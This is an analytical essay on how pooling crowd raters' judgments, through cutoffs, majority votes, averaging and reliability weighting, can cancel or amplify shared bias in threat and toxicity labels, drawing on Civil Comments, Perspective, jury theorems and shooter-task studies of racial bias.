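Suppose ten raters judge a comment and six call it a threat. In an earlier Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia discussions, the label would be "threat", because that dataset records only whether a majority of raters chose each category, according to TensorFlow's catalog. For Civil Comments, Jigsaw kept the share of raters who chose the category, here 0.6. According to Jigsaw's notes for a public competition on the data, each comment was shown to up to ten raters, though some were shown to many more. The first training example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* had four raters.

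The share of raters who saw a threat preserves some of their disagreement until someone applies a cutoff to turn it into a yes-or-no label. The competition counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and Community Data Science's *load perspective data*, a research script, applies the same cutoff to threats. That makes the comment about the councilman a threat. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) uses 0.7, so the same ratings would not make it a threat. With only four raters, two are enough to outweigh the other two at a cutoff of 0.5, while 0.7 requires three.

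Chance also affects the label near a cutoff. If exactly 60 percent of the public would call the comment a threat, ten randomly chosen raters will give it a score of 0.7 or more about 38 percent of the time.

Bruni and colleagues found that 1,457 comments in Civil Comments, fewer than one in a thousand, counted as threats at the 0.7 cutoff. Two of the researchers' raters, a doctoral candidate and a master's student, then judged these comments again using a written definition. They confirmed 1,076 as explicit threats and 56 as implicit ones, and rejected the other 325, or 22 percent. The two raters agreed almost perfectly across all the project's datasets, scoring 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

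The 325 comments may reflect a difference in definitions rather than mistakes by the crowd. The new definition describes a threat as mainly a way to intimidate or coerce someone, which Perspective's definition does not mention. Two people who follow the same guidelines can also agree on hard cases because the guidelines decide those cases, even if they decide them badly. In a dataset from the messaging service Telegram, the same two raters rejected 4,510 of 4,658 "judicial threats", many of them slogans such as "Lock her up!" Whether a demand to imprison a politician is a threat depends on the definition, so reading more carefully won't settle the question. Bruni and colleagues also rechecked only comments above the cutoff, so their count doesn't measure how many threats most raters missed.

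A model's score needs a cutoff too. Bruni and colleagues ran Perspective on their finished collection, which includes synthetic messages, and again used a cutoff of 0.7. Of the messages Perspective flagged as explicit threats, 96 percent met their definition of one. But it caught only 22 percent of the explicit threats and about 0.5 percent of the implicit ones. A lower cutoff would catch more threats but also wrongly flag more harmless messages.

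Perspective's scores are also harder to interpret than Jigsaw's phrase about likelihood suggests. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized them against a dataset that was half toxic, whereas only 8 percent of comments in Civil Comments are toxic. Even if the scores were otherwise exact, a Civil Comments comment with a toxicity score of 0.7 would have about a 17 percent chance of being toxic, not the 70 percent a moderator might assume.

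### What a majority vote takes for granted

Replacing ten answers with the most popular one is reasonable if the comment has one right answer, each rater has a better than even chance of finding it, and the raters' errors are independent. Errors are independent if, once we know whether the comment is a threat, learning that one rater got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether the next rater will. Having raters work separately doesn't guarantee this. If all three conditions hold, disagreement is mostly noise, and the majority vote removes much of it.

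Each of these assumptions may fail for threats. There may be no single right answer to how frightening a comment is, because the same comment can frighten one reader and amuse another. Raters who grew up with the same stereotype can make the same mistake without ever meeting. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) also point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that different small groups usually judge different comments, so the majority in one group may treat a phrase as hateful while the majority in another accepts it. The labels then contradict each other, even if every rater was consistent.

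Some researchers define the right answer as the average opinion. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) do this in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, and compare their approach with American obscenity law, which asked how an "average person" would judge a work by community standards. But they acknowledge that researchers may want to exclude some influences on the average, such as the race of the person in a profile picture. The average can therefore be wrong even under their approach, and in their simulations majority voting tended to increase this kind of bias.

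Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's judgments separately and combined the predictions only at the end. On seven tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, this worked as well as or better than training on majority labels. The model's uncertainty also matched the raters' disagreement more closely. So developers can preserve minority opinions during training without losing accuracy, at least on these tasks. But the researchers measured accuracy against the majority's label, so their results cannot show that a dissenting rater was right.

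### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same influence. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives raters different weights without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. It works in a loop:

1. Make a first guess at every label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses and estimate how often she misses a threat and how often she flags something harmless.
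3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each message is a threat, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weight of a rater's vote depends on *a*, the chance that she says "threat" when a message is a threat, and *b*, the chance that she says it when the message is harmless. Her vote for "threat" multiplies the odds that the message is a threat by *a*/*b*, and her vote for "harmless" multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). A careful rater might catch 90 percent of threats and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless messages, so her "threat" vote multiplies the odds by 18. If two careless raters each catch 60 percent of threats and wrongly flag 40 percent of harmless messages, each of their "harmless" votes multiplies the odds by two thirds. If the odds start even, the three votes bring them to 8 to 1 that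 the message is a threat, so the careful rater outvotes the other two.

This method improves on majority voting when some raters are lazy, but it measures reliability against labels that the same raters produced. Suppose five raters judge 100 messages and all agree on 60 of them, 30 threats and 30 harmless. The other 40 quote violent lyrics by a local rapper. Two raters recognize the lyrics and correctly mark the messages as harmless, while the other three mark them as threats.

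The first guess follows the majority, so it counts 70 threats. The two raters who know the lyrics then seem to have missed 40 of them. Their votes lose influence, the 40 labels stay as they are, and the loop stops with the wrong answer:

| Raters | Threats missed, by the method's estimate | Threats missed, in fact | Harmless messages flagged, by the method's estimate | Harmless messages flagged, in fact |
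|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three who don't know the lyrics | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 40 of 70 |
| Two who know the lyrics | 40 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 |

A different first guess could lead the method to the correct labels, but those labels would score worse on its own measure of fit. Like majority voting, the method assumes that raters err independently. Under that assumption, three people are less likely than two to make the same 40 mistakes, so the method attributes the mistakes to the two. The three actually make the same mistakes because none of them knows the songs.

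An outside check could correct this. If the developer knew the true answers for even a few of the lyrics, the check would show that the two dissenting raters were the reliable ones. Test questions covering only the 60 easy messages would not help, because all five raters would get them right. If the developer wrote the test answers without knowing the songs, the test would screen out the two raters who understood the messages.

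### When the people concerned are outvoted

The better-informed raters in this example are a minority, and something similar can happen with real posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which raters from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently from graduate students. On a general crowd-work platform, people from those communities would be few and usually outvoted.

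In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) ask how the group that a statement targets would rate it. In their data, five people scored each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and answered questions about their backgrounds and online experiences. One model predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts how a particular person would score the comment, and the researchers used it to estimate how people in the targeted group would score it.

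This reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points, compared with a model that ignored who the raters were. For comments that the group found at least somewhat offensive, a related error fell from 0.96 to 0.80, which is still large on a five-point scale. The system also has trouble identifying targets. In 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58 percent of the time and was at least partly right 81 percent of the time.

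These figures measure how well a model can predict the targeted group's ratings, not how often the group disagrees with the majority or which side is right. Fleisig and colleagues separately argue for listening to the group because its members suffer the harm and usually know the most about it. They also warn that predicted opinions cannot replace the people themselves, and that members of a group disagree with one another.

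Their argument is convincing for insults, but threats involve two people with something at stake. The councilman knows whether he has received other messages like this one, and the commenter may belong to a community where "pay him a visit" is an ordinary way to suggest lobbying. Giving more weight to raters who resemble the councilman protects the target, while favoring those who resemble the commenter protects someone who may be innocent. In the video of the man reaching into his pocket, the threat label harms the man himself.

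Munir and colleagues take the criticism of majority voting furthest. They began with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 346 that dealt substantially with how people or models label data. They conclude that majority voting discriminates against minorities, and they call it a fallacy to treat raters as "noisy sensors" whose disagreements need cleaning up. In one study they cite, changing the makeup of a simulated jury of raters changed 14 percent of toxicity verdicts. In another, about hate speech in conflict zones, disagreement between raters reached 71 percent.

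The review is good evidence that this criticism is now widespread in research on data labeling, but weaker evidence of how often majority voting gives a harmful result. Munir and colleagues looked for themes in the papers rather than combining the papers' measurements, and their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which critics of standard labeling are more likely to use. The 14 percent of verdicts that changed still matter to the people whose comments were affected, but the other 86 percent stayed the same.

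Despite the criticism, majority voting is still the most common way to combine raters' answers, according to Belay and colleagues. They propose grouping raters who tend to agree and modeling each group separately, but they too score their results against majority labels. This is an awkward test for a method meant to preserve minority views, because a model loses points for giving the minority's answer even when that answer is right.

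### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Defenders of majority voting can fairly reply that some raters who disagree weren't paying attention. They click quickly, misread a "not", or choose the same button every time, so keeping every dissenting answer would keep a lot of careless answers. Belay and colleagues, who criticize majority voting, list poor-quality work among the causes of disagreement, along with unclear instructions, ambiguous text and differences in outlook. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) describes a dataset about sarcasm, condescension and similar qualities, and reports that scores for raters' trustworthiness were useful even for such subjective labels.

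The simplest way to check whether a rater is careless is probably to show her the same comment again a week later, since she should usually repeat a real opinion but often won't repeat a random click. Her reasons help too, because someone who explains that the comment quotes a song has plainly read it. Rob (2017), a blogger who discusses data labeling, suggests comparing demographic groups on questions with known answers, and checking whether, for example, women agree with other women more than with men. Carelessness is a plausible explanation if the dissenters make unrelated choices, but much less plausible if they keep agreeing with one another on the same sort of comment.

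Another test is whether information about a rater helps to predict her answers. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, a model given only the text missed individual ratings by 0.88 points on average. Adding the raters' demographic details and survey answers reduced this error to 0.69, so their disagreement was not all random. But no single detail about a rater reduced the error much. Adding race alone left it at 0.88, and adding only the most useful survey answer, about whether toxic posts are a problem, lowered it to 0.87.

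Mokhberian and colleagues got a smaller improvement when they trained a model on each rater's habits. On a set of tweets, a model trained on pooled labels scored 66.8 out of 100 at predicting individual raters' answers, and their model scored about 69.7. The method of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues scored only 61.9, because it learns each rater separately and many raters had labeled too few tweets. Much of the disagreement therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may well be carelessness. Predictable answers can also be careless, since a rater who always clicks "not a threat" is the easiest to predict.

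None of these tests can distinguish a correct opinion from a prejudice. A rater who adds ten points whenever a man is Black may do so again next week, give a fluent reason and agree with many others, so she will look like a thoughtful rater with a stable view. Only an outcome check, which compares ratings with the facts, could show whether she is right about danger. For the comment about the councilman, this could mean checking whether its author had planned to hurt him. Civil Comments contains readers' reactions but no such information.

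### What training adds

A model trained on these labels learns whichever patterns help it reproduce them. With enough examples, it can learn to ignore random errors, which mostly don't form a pattern, but it will usually learn the pattern created by a bias that raters share. Training can also create errors that weren't in any of the labels.

Perspective's early toxicity model often scored harmless sentences containing certain words for identities higher than toxic sentences. Borkan and colleagues tested it on simple sentences that were clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever group they mentioned. When they randomly paired harmless sentences containing "homosexual" with toxic sentences from the rest of the set, the model gave the toxic sentence the higher score only 43 percent of the time, worse than chance. For "gay" the figure was 57 percent.

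Earlier work that Borkan and colleagues discuss traced much of this problem to the training data, where an unusually high share of comments with these words were toxic. Civil Comments has a similar imbalance, with raters judging 28 percent of the comments that mention gay people toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. Even if every label were correct, a model could learn that the word "gay" itself signals toxicity, and then penalize someone who writes "I am a gay man".

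Jigsaw reduced the problem by adding harmless examples that contained the affected words. In a later version, the figure rose from 43 to 91 percent for "homosexual" and from 57 to 84 percent for "gay". On real comments, the improvement was clear for short ones, but Borkan and colleagues found only a slight improvement across comments of all lengths. Even on short comments, results did not improve for some groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as Black and Asian people. The researchers acknowledge that the results on real comments also depend on the raters having labeled them correctly. If most raters shared a bias against a group, a model that copied them would look accurate.

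A cutoff can widen the gap between groups even when the model has learned exactly how often raters call each group's messages threats. Suppose raters call 55 percent of the messages in one dialect threats and 45 percent of those in another, and the model can distinguish messages only by dialect. If it reports probabilities, the gap stays at ten percentage points. If it must choose the more likely label for each message, it will call every message in the first dialect a threat and none in the second.

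A model's mistakes can spread to other models. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and found that developers had used it to remove toxic text from training data, to label new datasets and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, a language model trained on the filtered text sees less of that dialect, and a test that relies on Perspective won't mark the model down for making the same mistake. Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification, but they have not measured how much the bias grows from one step to the next. The best direct evidence that training enlarges a skew still concerns toxicity and identity words, and the effect may not be the same size for threats.

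## When pooling cancels error and when it enlarges bias

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analyzed visitors' guesses about the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. According to figures in *Leveraging Diversity*, by the social scientist Scott Page, a typical guess missed by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses missed by less than one. People have cited this result ever since as evidence that crowds are wise. The visitors had no obvious reason to err in the same direction, but people judging whether a stranger is dangerous may have one. Simple algebra shows how much such shared error matters.

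### Averaging and shared bias

Suppose a video clip has a correct threat rating, θ, between 0 and 100, such as the actual chance that the man in it was about to attack. (If no correct rating exists, neither do errors, and pooling has nothing to cancel.) Write one rater's judgment as

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ.

Here b is the shared bias and eᵢ is that rater's idiosyncratic error. The idiosyncratic errors are independent of one another, have a mean of zero and have a standard deviation of σ. When N raters judge the clip, their average rating is θ + b + ē, where ē is the mean of their N idiosyncratic errors. The average is therefore wrong by b + ē, and its squared error is

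(b + ē)² = b² + 2bē + ē².

Now imagine repeating the exercise with many different sets of N raters. The middle term comes to zero on average, because ē does. The last term comes to σ²/N, because independent errors partly offset one another. This leaves

expected squared error = b² + σ²/N.

Hiring more raters shrinks σ²/N but leaves b² unchanged. With invented values of b = 15 and σ = 25, the expected squared error is 225 + 625 = 850 for one rater and 225 + 25 = 250 for 25 raters. However many raters the developer hires, the expected squared error never falls below 225, which corresponds to an error of 15 points.

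Averaging still helps a lot here, and most of the benefit comes from the first couple of dozen raters. But the average of a large biased crowd is less likely than a single rater to land within five points of the correct rating. If the idiosyncratic errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 13 percent for one rater, 15 percent for the average of five, 2 percent for 25 and close to zero for 100. One person's random error sometimes offsets the shared bias, and averaging removes these helpful errors along with the harmful ones.

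Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, found a similar pattern with a jar of 636 candies. Guesses from 105 students averaged 531, or 16.5 percent too low. The researchers then drew smaller groups at random from the same guesses. Groups of five had the best chance of averaging within 5 percent of the truth, at 14 percent, and a single guess was more likely to come that close than the average of 20 or more. When students estimated the length of a paper strip, their average was only 1.8 percent off, and larger groups did steadily better.

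### Correlated errors

So far the only error that raters share is the constant b. They can also go wrong together on a particular clip. A streetlight glints off a phone, say, and most of them take it for a blade. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors once b has been set aside: 0 if one rater's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. Page gives the expected squared error for this case, which in the notation used here is

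b² + σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N)ρσ².

As the crowd grows, σ²/N approaches zero, but the last term approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.2 and σ is still 25, that limit is 125, the same as the random error left after averaging five independent raters.

| Number of raters | Expected squared error, independent | Expected squared error, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 850 |
| 5 | 350 | 450 |
| 25 | 250 | 370 |
| 100 | 231 | 355 |
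| No limit | 225 | 350 |

If the errors of N raters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments reduces random error as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judgments would. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size reduces random error no more than five independent raters would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

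Raters who work separately can still have correlated errors, because the same causes affect them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even noise or heat among these causes.

AI models provide some of the clearest measurements of shared error, because researchers can put thousands of identical questions to them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges that chose the better of two answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so pooling all ten reduced random variation about as much as pooling 3.5 independent judges would. Three stronger models from different companies were right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Accurate judges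 can therefore still be poor checks on one another. These figures don't measure how often the majority is right, and human raters may well be more independent than language models.

It's easy to confuse b with ρ, since both involve errors that raters share. The bias b has the same direction on every clip, while correlated errors change direction from clip to clip. For example, raters all score one man too high because of the glint, and another too low because he smiles while reaching for a knife. Over a thousand clips these correlated errors roughly balance, so the average rating for the whole collection can be about right even if many individual labels are wrong. The bias raises the ratings of all thousand clips by 15 points, so it stays in the average. A developer who knew b could subtract it, but knowing ρ only helps her decide how far to trust an average.

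A bias against one group can also be partly hidden in ρ. Suppose raters add ten points for Black men and none for white men, and the collection contains equal numbers of each. If a developer has the correct ratings and uses them to compute a single bias for all the clips, she will get five points. The remaining error, five points too high for Black men and five too low for white men, will look like errors that raters happen to share on particular clips. If the raters' independent errors have a standard deviation of 25, the correlation will be only about 0.04. Both figures look fairly harmless, and neither shows that the bias differs between the two groups. To see that, she has to compute b for each group separately.

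### The diversity prediction theorem

Defenders of crowds often appeal to a result of Page's, the diversity prediction theorem. Let c be the crowd's average judgment. Then

(c − θ)² = mean of (xᵢ − θ)² − mean of (xᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the judgments. For the guesses Galton collected of an ox's weight, Page gives 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4.

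The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the people who produced them were independent, unbiased or sensible. Because the spread can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. This is useful when nobody can tell who the experts are. But the crowd can still be inaccurate, and more disagreement among its members wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

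If the correct rating for a harmless man is 10 and three raters give him 20, 30 and 40, the crowd's average is 30 and its squared error is 400. The average individual squared error is 467 and the spread is 67. If the raters instead say 0, 30 and 60, the spread rises to 600, but the average individual error rises to 1,000, so the crowd's error is still 400. People often mistakenly assume that individual error stays fixed as the spread increases. When Nobre and Fontanari drew thousands of random groups from their students' guesses about the candies, they found almost no correlation between a group's diversity and its error.

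The same researchers asked the students who had judged the paper strip so well to guess the number of pages in a book. The book had 784 pages, and the average guess was 561, which is 28.4 percent too low. That average was still better than 63 percent of the individual guesses, so a crowd can beat most of its members and be badly wrong. Nobre and Fontanari conclude that the famous accuracy of crowds is an illusion that arises because people remember the successes. Three experiments with students at one university are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but they do show that a group's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to the same group's accuracy on the next.

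Diversity can help if people notice different things. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated forecasters who each used a few clues to predict whether an outcome would be good or bad. When forecasters could copy more successful ones, they came to rely on the same clues, and their majority verdict became less accurate. The most accurate majorities came from forecasters who worked alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong, although these forecasters were individually the least accurate. For threat labels, this suggests recruiting some raters who watch a man's hands and others who watch his surroundings. Recruiting people from many backgrounds will help less if they have all learned the same stereotype.

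### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse

Voting can make a bias larger, while averaging can at most preserve it. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the main result about voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, their votes are independent, and each person has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

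In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to p, the chance that each voter is right. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 98 percent of the time. When p is below one half, the same reasoning makes the majority likely to be wrong. At 0.4, a group of 101 will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and adding more voters makes the error even more likely.

Pooling can enlarge bias even when raters are right more than half the time overall. Suppose raters are right about 90 percent of the time when judging harmless white men and 40 percent of the time when judging harmless Black men. With equal numbers of each, they are right 65 percent of the time. A majority vote of 101 such raters will clear almost every white man and wrongly flag about 98 percent of the Black men.

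### How a vote widens a gap

Suppose raters give the man who reaches into his pocket for a phone an average score of 45 if he is white and 55 if he is Black, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about the spread Park found in ratings of the Goetz case. If the scores follow a bell curve and each rater calls anyone above 50 a threat, about 40 percent will call him a threat if he is white and about 60 percent if he is Black, though he is harmless in both cases.

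If a developer averages the votes, she will record 0.6 for the Black man and 0.4 for the white man, and the gap will stay at 20 points. If she takes a majority vote of 11 independent raters, they will flag the Black man slightly more than 75 percent of the time and the white man slightly less than 25 percent, a gap of about 51 points. With 101 raters, the gap is about 96 points. The majority vote turns a modest difference in how people see the two men into nearly opposite verdicts, even though no rater has become more prejudiced.

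With a less ambiguous clip, 35 percent of raters might see a threat when the man is Black and 20 percent when he is white. The raters are still biased, but both figures are below one half, so a majority vote of 101 raters will practically always clear the white man and will flag the Black man about once in 1,000 times.

| How the developer pools the votes | Gap if 60% and 40% of raters see a threat | Gap if 35% and 20% do |
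|---|---|---|
| Average of the votes | 20 points | 15 points |
| Majority of 11 | 51 points | 14 points |
| Majority of 101 | 96 points | 0.1 points |

For a harmless man in the less ambiguous clip, this is a real improvement, and he has no reason to care what the raters would have thought of him individually. The trouble is that voting has hidden the bias rather than removed it. An auditor who saw only the final labels would find almost no difference between the groups. If the developer later decided to miss fewer real threats, and flagged anyone whom at least 30 percent of raters found threatening, the same 101 raters would flag the Black man about 84 percent of the time and the white man less than 1 percent. (Requiring unanimity moves the cutoff to the opposite extreme.)

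So the effect of a shared bias on a vote depends less on its size than on which side of the cutoff it puts each group. A 20-point difference can produce a 96-point gap, while a 15-point difference can produce almost none. The same is true of missed threats. If only 40 percent of raters recognize the danger from someone who looks respectable to them, a majority vote of 101 raters will miss it about 98 percent of the time.

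Voting can still work well. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) cites evidence that when many doctors independently judge whether a patient has cancer, their pooled verdict can beat that of the best individual doctor. It also cites simulations in which averaging and majority voting performed about equally well. Voting works in such cases because most voters are right most of the time, which a developer can't assume about judgments of threat without checking them against outcomes.

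### Voters who make the same mistakes

The 96-point gap depends on the assumption that every clip of a harmless Black man looks threatening to 60 percent of raters, and every clip of a harmless white man to 40 percent. Real clips are unlikely to meet this assumption because some are more misleading than others, and this variation can change the result completely.

Suppose that in half the clips the man moves suddenly, and 80 percent of raters see a threat if he is Black and 60 percent if he is white. In the other half he moves slowly, and the figures are 40 and 20 percent. The overall averages are still 60 percent for Black men and 40 percent for white men, and race still adds 20 points to every clip. But a majority vote of 101 raters will now flag nearly everyone who moves suddenly, which is unfair to them, and clear nearly everyone who moves slowly, whatever his race. It will flag about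 51 percent of the Black men and 49 percent of the white men, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to two, because race almost never moves a clip across the cutoff.

The votes in this example are dependent because a sudden movement affects many raters at once, and this limits how much voting can help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. Larger groups still do better in this version, but a very large group's chance of being right approaches only the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, contains a matching result: majority voting has an error rate that no number of extra voters can remove if and only if shared circumstances can push the whole group below an even chance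 of being right.

Judges do make the same errors in practice, at least when they are AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Dependence between raters also limits the harm. If all the raters always voted alike, a majority of 101 would match a single rater, and the gap in the earlier example would stay at 20 points. Developers usually try to make raters as independent as possible, for good reasons, but if most raters are wrong about one group and right about another, independence makes the majority more consistently wrong about the first group.

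### Discussion and social influence

Raters usually work alone, while jurors and committees hear one another's opinions. Becker and colleagues tested the simplest kind of influence, in which people see only how others voted. In each of 60 trials, a group of 20 people answered a factual question with two options, saw the group's answers and could change their own. They earned money for being right. In the 33 groups where most people were right at the start, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 groups where most were wrong, it fell by 6.3 points. (One group began evenly split.)

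People in the majority rarely change their minds, so most of the changes come from the minority. People who were wrong did revise their answers more often than people who were right, 21 percent against 13 percent, but not often enough to correct groups that began with a wrong majority. In one trial, a wrong majority of 53 percent grew to 74 percent. Someone who saw only the final vote would probably take it for a confident verdict, though the group had begun almost evenly split.

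Exchanging numerical estimates instead of votes improves a group's average estimate but doesn't necessarily improve its vote. Becker and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal and then saw one another's estimates. The average estimate rose from 435 to 466, slightly closer to the true count of 729. But if the question had been whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share of people with the wrong answer would have risen from 74 to 84 percent. Similarly, raters who exchange threat scores could make their average score more accurate and still become more likely to choose the wrong label.

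Influence can make a group look more certain even when the average doesn't move. Suppose the three raters who gave a harmless man 20, 30 and 40 talk it over and all settle on 30. The crowd's squared error is still 400, but the average individual squared error has fallen from 467 to 400. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) gives an identity in which the change in individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in spread, so the whole improvement here comes from reduced disagreement. The raters are more accurate by this measure, but the developer now has three identical ratings and no sign that anyone was unsure.

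The best argument for real deliberation is that it lets people exchange reasons and facts. In the earlier example of the violent lyrics, the two raters who recognized the songs lost the vote, but in a conversation they could have told the other three, who would probably have changed their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deliberation makes people's votes more alike because it gives them the same sources, but that it usually also improves their judgment by giving each of them more evidence. It describes this improvement as a conjecture, though. A group can share misleading evidence just as easily.

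The experimental evidence that discussion helps is mixed. In one data set that Becker and colleagues reanalyzed, participants could chat freely about numerical questions, and their average estimate became more accurate in 55 percent of the trials, not much better than chance. Becker and colleagues also cite research on juries suggesting that the initial majority usually prevails, even when jurors can argue. The three jurors who first held out in the Goetz trial and then joined the rest fit this pattern, though they may have been right at first. Becker and colleagues recommend independent votes where people must vote, and suggest that people share facts but not their verdicts where discussion is unavoidable.

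Whether influence helps or harms a group's accuracy depends largely on its members' first estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if their first estimates were lopsided, with most people guessing low and a few guessing far too high. A few extreme guesses can badly distort a plain average, and conversation often reduces their weight. Threat ratings capped at 100 leave less room for extreme guesses, so raters may gain less from talking.

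### Conditions for pooling threat judgments

The psychologists Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer argued in 1996 that whether groups outperform individuals depends on how they combine opinions and on how much, and in what way, their members are biased. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) summarizes their view. For threat labels, the main conditions are these:

- **Pooling helps** when raters' errors are largely independent and, for an average, the shared bias is small compared with individual error. For a majority vote, most raters must be right about each kind of case, including each group of people, and not just right overall.
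- **Pooling preserves a bias** when most raters lean the same way and the developer averages their scores or keeps the share of votes. A majority vote also preserves it if raters nearly always vote alike.
- **Pooling enlarges a bias** when raters vote fairly independently and their shared tendency puts one group above the cutoff and another below it. More raters then widen the gap, and letting them see one another's votes will usually widen it further.

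## What tests of threat perception show

How much pooling helps depends on how much of their error people share, which can't be worked out by algebra alone. Psychologists have tried to measure it by changing only the race of the person in a picture and recording how judgments change. Other researchers have pooled people's judgments of defendants or streets and compared them with arrests or killings. Those comparisons matter because people can agree closely and still all be wrong.

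### Guns, wallets and race

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in the Bronx ordered a 22-year-old immigrant named Amadou Diallo not to move. Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots at him. His death led a group of psychologists to ask whether the officers would have reacted differently to a white man, and they built a simple video game to study the question.

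In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues describe the game, which psychologists now call the shooter task. A man suddenly appears against a background such as a park or a train station. He is Black or white, and he holds a gun, a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Each man appears as often with a harmless object as with a gun, so his race doesn't help the player choose the right button. The player loses 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one, so shooting is the safer choice when the player is in doubt.

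In the first experiment, 40 students, all but one of them white, had 850 milliseconds to respond to each picture. They chose wrongly only about 4 percent of the time, but they shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed white men. A second experiment cut the time to 630 milliseconds, and the racial difference appeared in errors instead of speed.

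| The man in the picture | Average response time with 850 ms allowed | Errors per 20 pictures with 630 ms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, white | 554 ms | 2.46 |
| Armed, Black | 544 ms | 1.48 |
| Unarmed, white | 623 ms | 2.40 |
| Unarmed, Black | 634 ms | 3.29 |

Players might make these errors because they are worse at recognizing guns when the man is Black, or because they need less evidence before they shoot him. Correll and colleagues tested these explanations with signal detection theory, which separately estimates how well people distinguish two kinds of case and where they set their threshold for acting. Players distinguished armed from unarmed men equally well for both races, but their threshold for shooting was about 0.27 standard deviations lower for Black men. The method can't distinguish a lower threshold from a tendency to see every Black man as more threatening by the same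 amount, because both produce the same errors. Either would be a shared bias, which averaging the players' judgments would not remove.

A majority vote would still have worked well on most of these pictures, since most players got them right. But some pictures drew far more errors than others. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every picture, a majority of 11 hurried players would have shot fewer than 1 in 200 of the unarmed men of either race. In fact, more than 90 percent of the players shot one particular unarmed Black man, and a larger crowd would have been even more likely to shoot him. Several of the hardest pictures contained a misleading detail, such as a stripe on a man's shorts that looked like a gun.

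The error figures in the table leave out the six hardest pictures. With all the pictures included, players did not shoot significantly more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, probably because four of the six showed unarmed white men. The difference for armed men did not depend on whether the six pictures were included.

The players' own prejudice did not predict how biased they were. In a third experiment, students' bias varied with how far they thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, and with how much contact they had with Black people. In a fourth, Black and white participants from the local community were equally biased. Correll and colleagues also describe a 1980 study in which sixth-grade boys judged drawings of incidents such as two boys bumping into each other in a hallway. Both Black and white boys thought the behavior was meaner and more threatening when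 the artist had shaded the skin of the boy doing it to make him look Black. If people can absorb a stereotype without endorsing it, a developer can't remove it from her labels by hiring raters who sincerely reject it, and hiring more Black raters may not be enough either.

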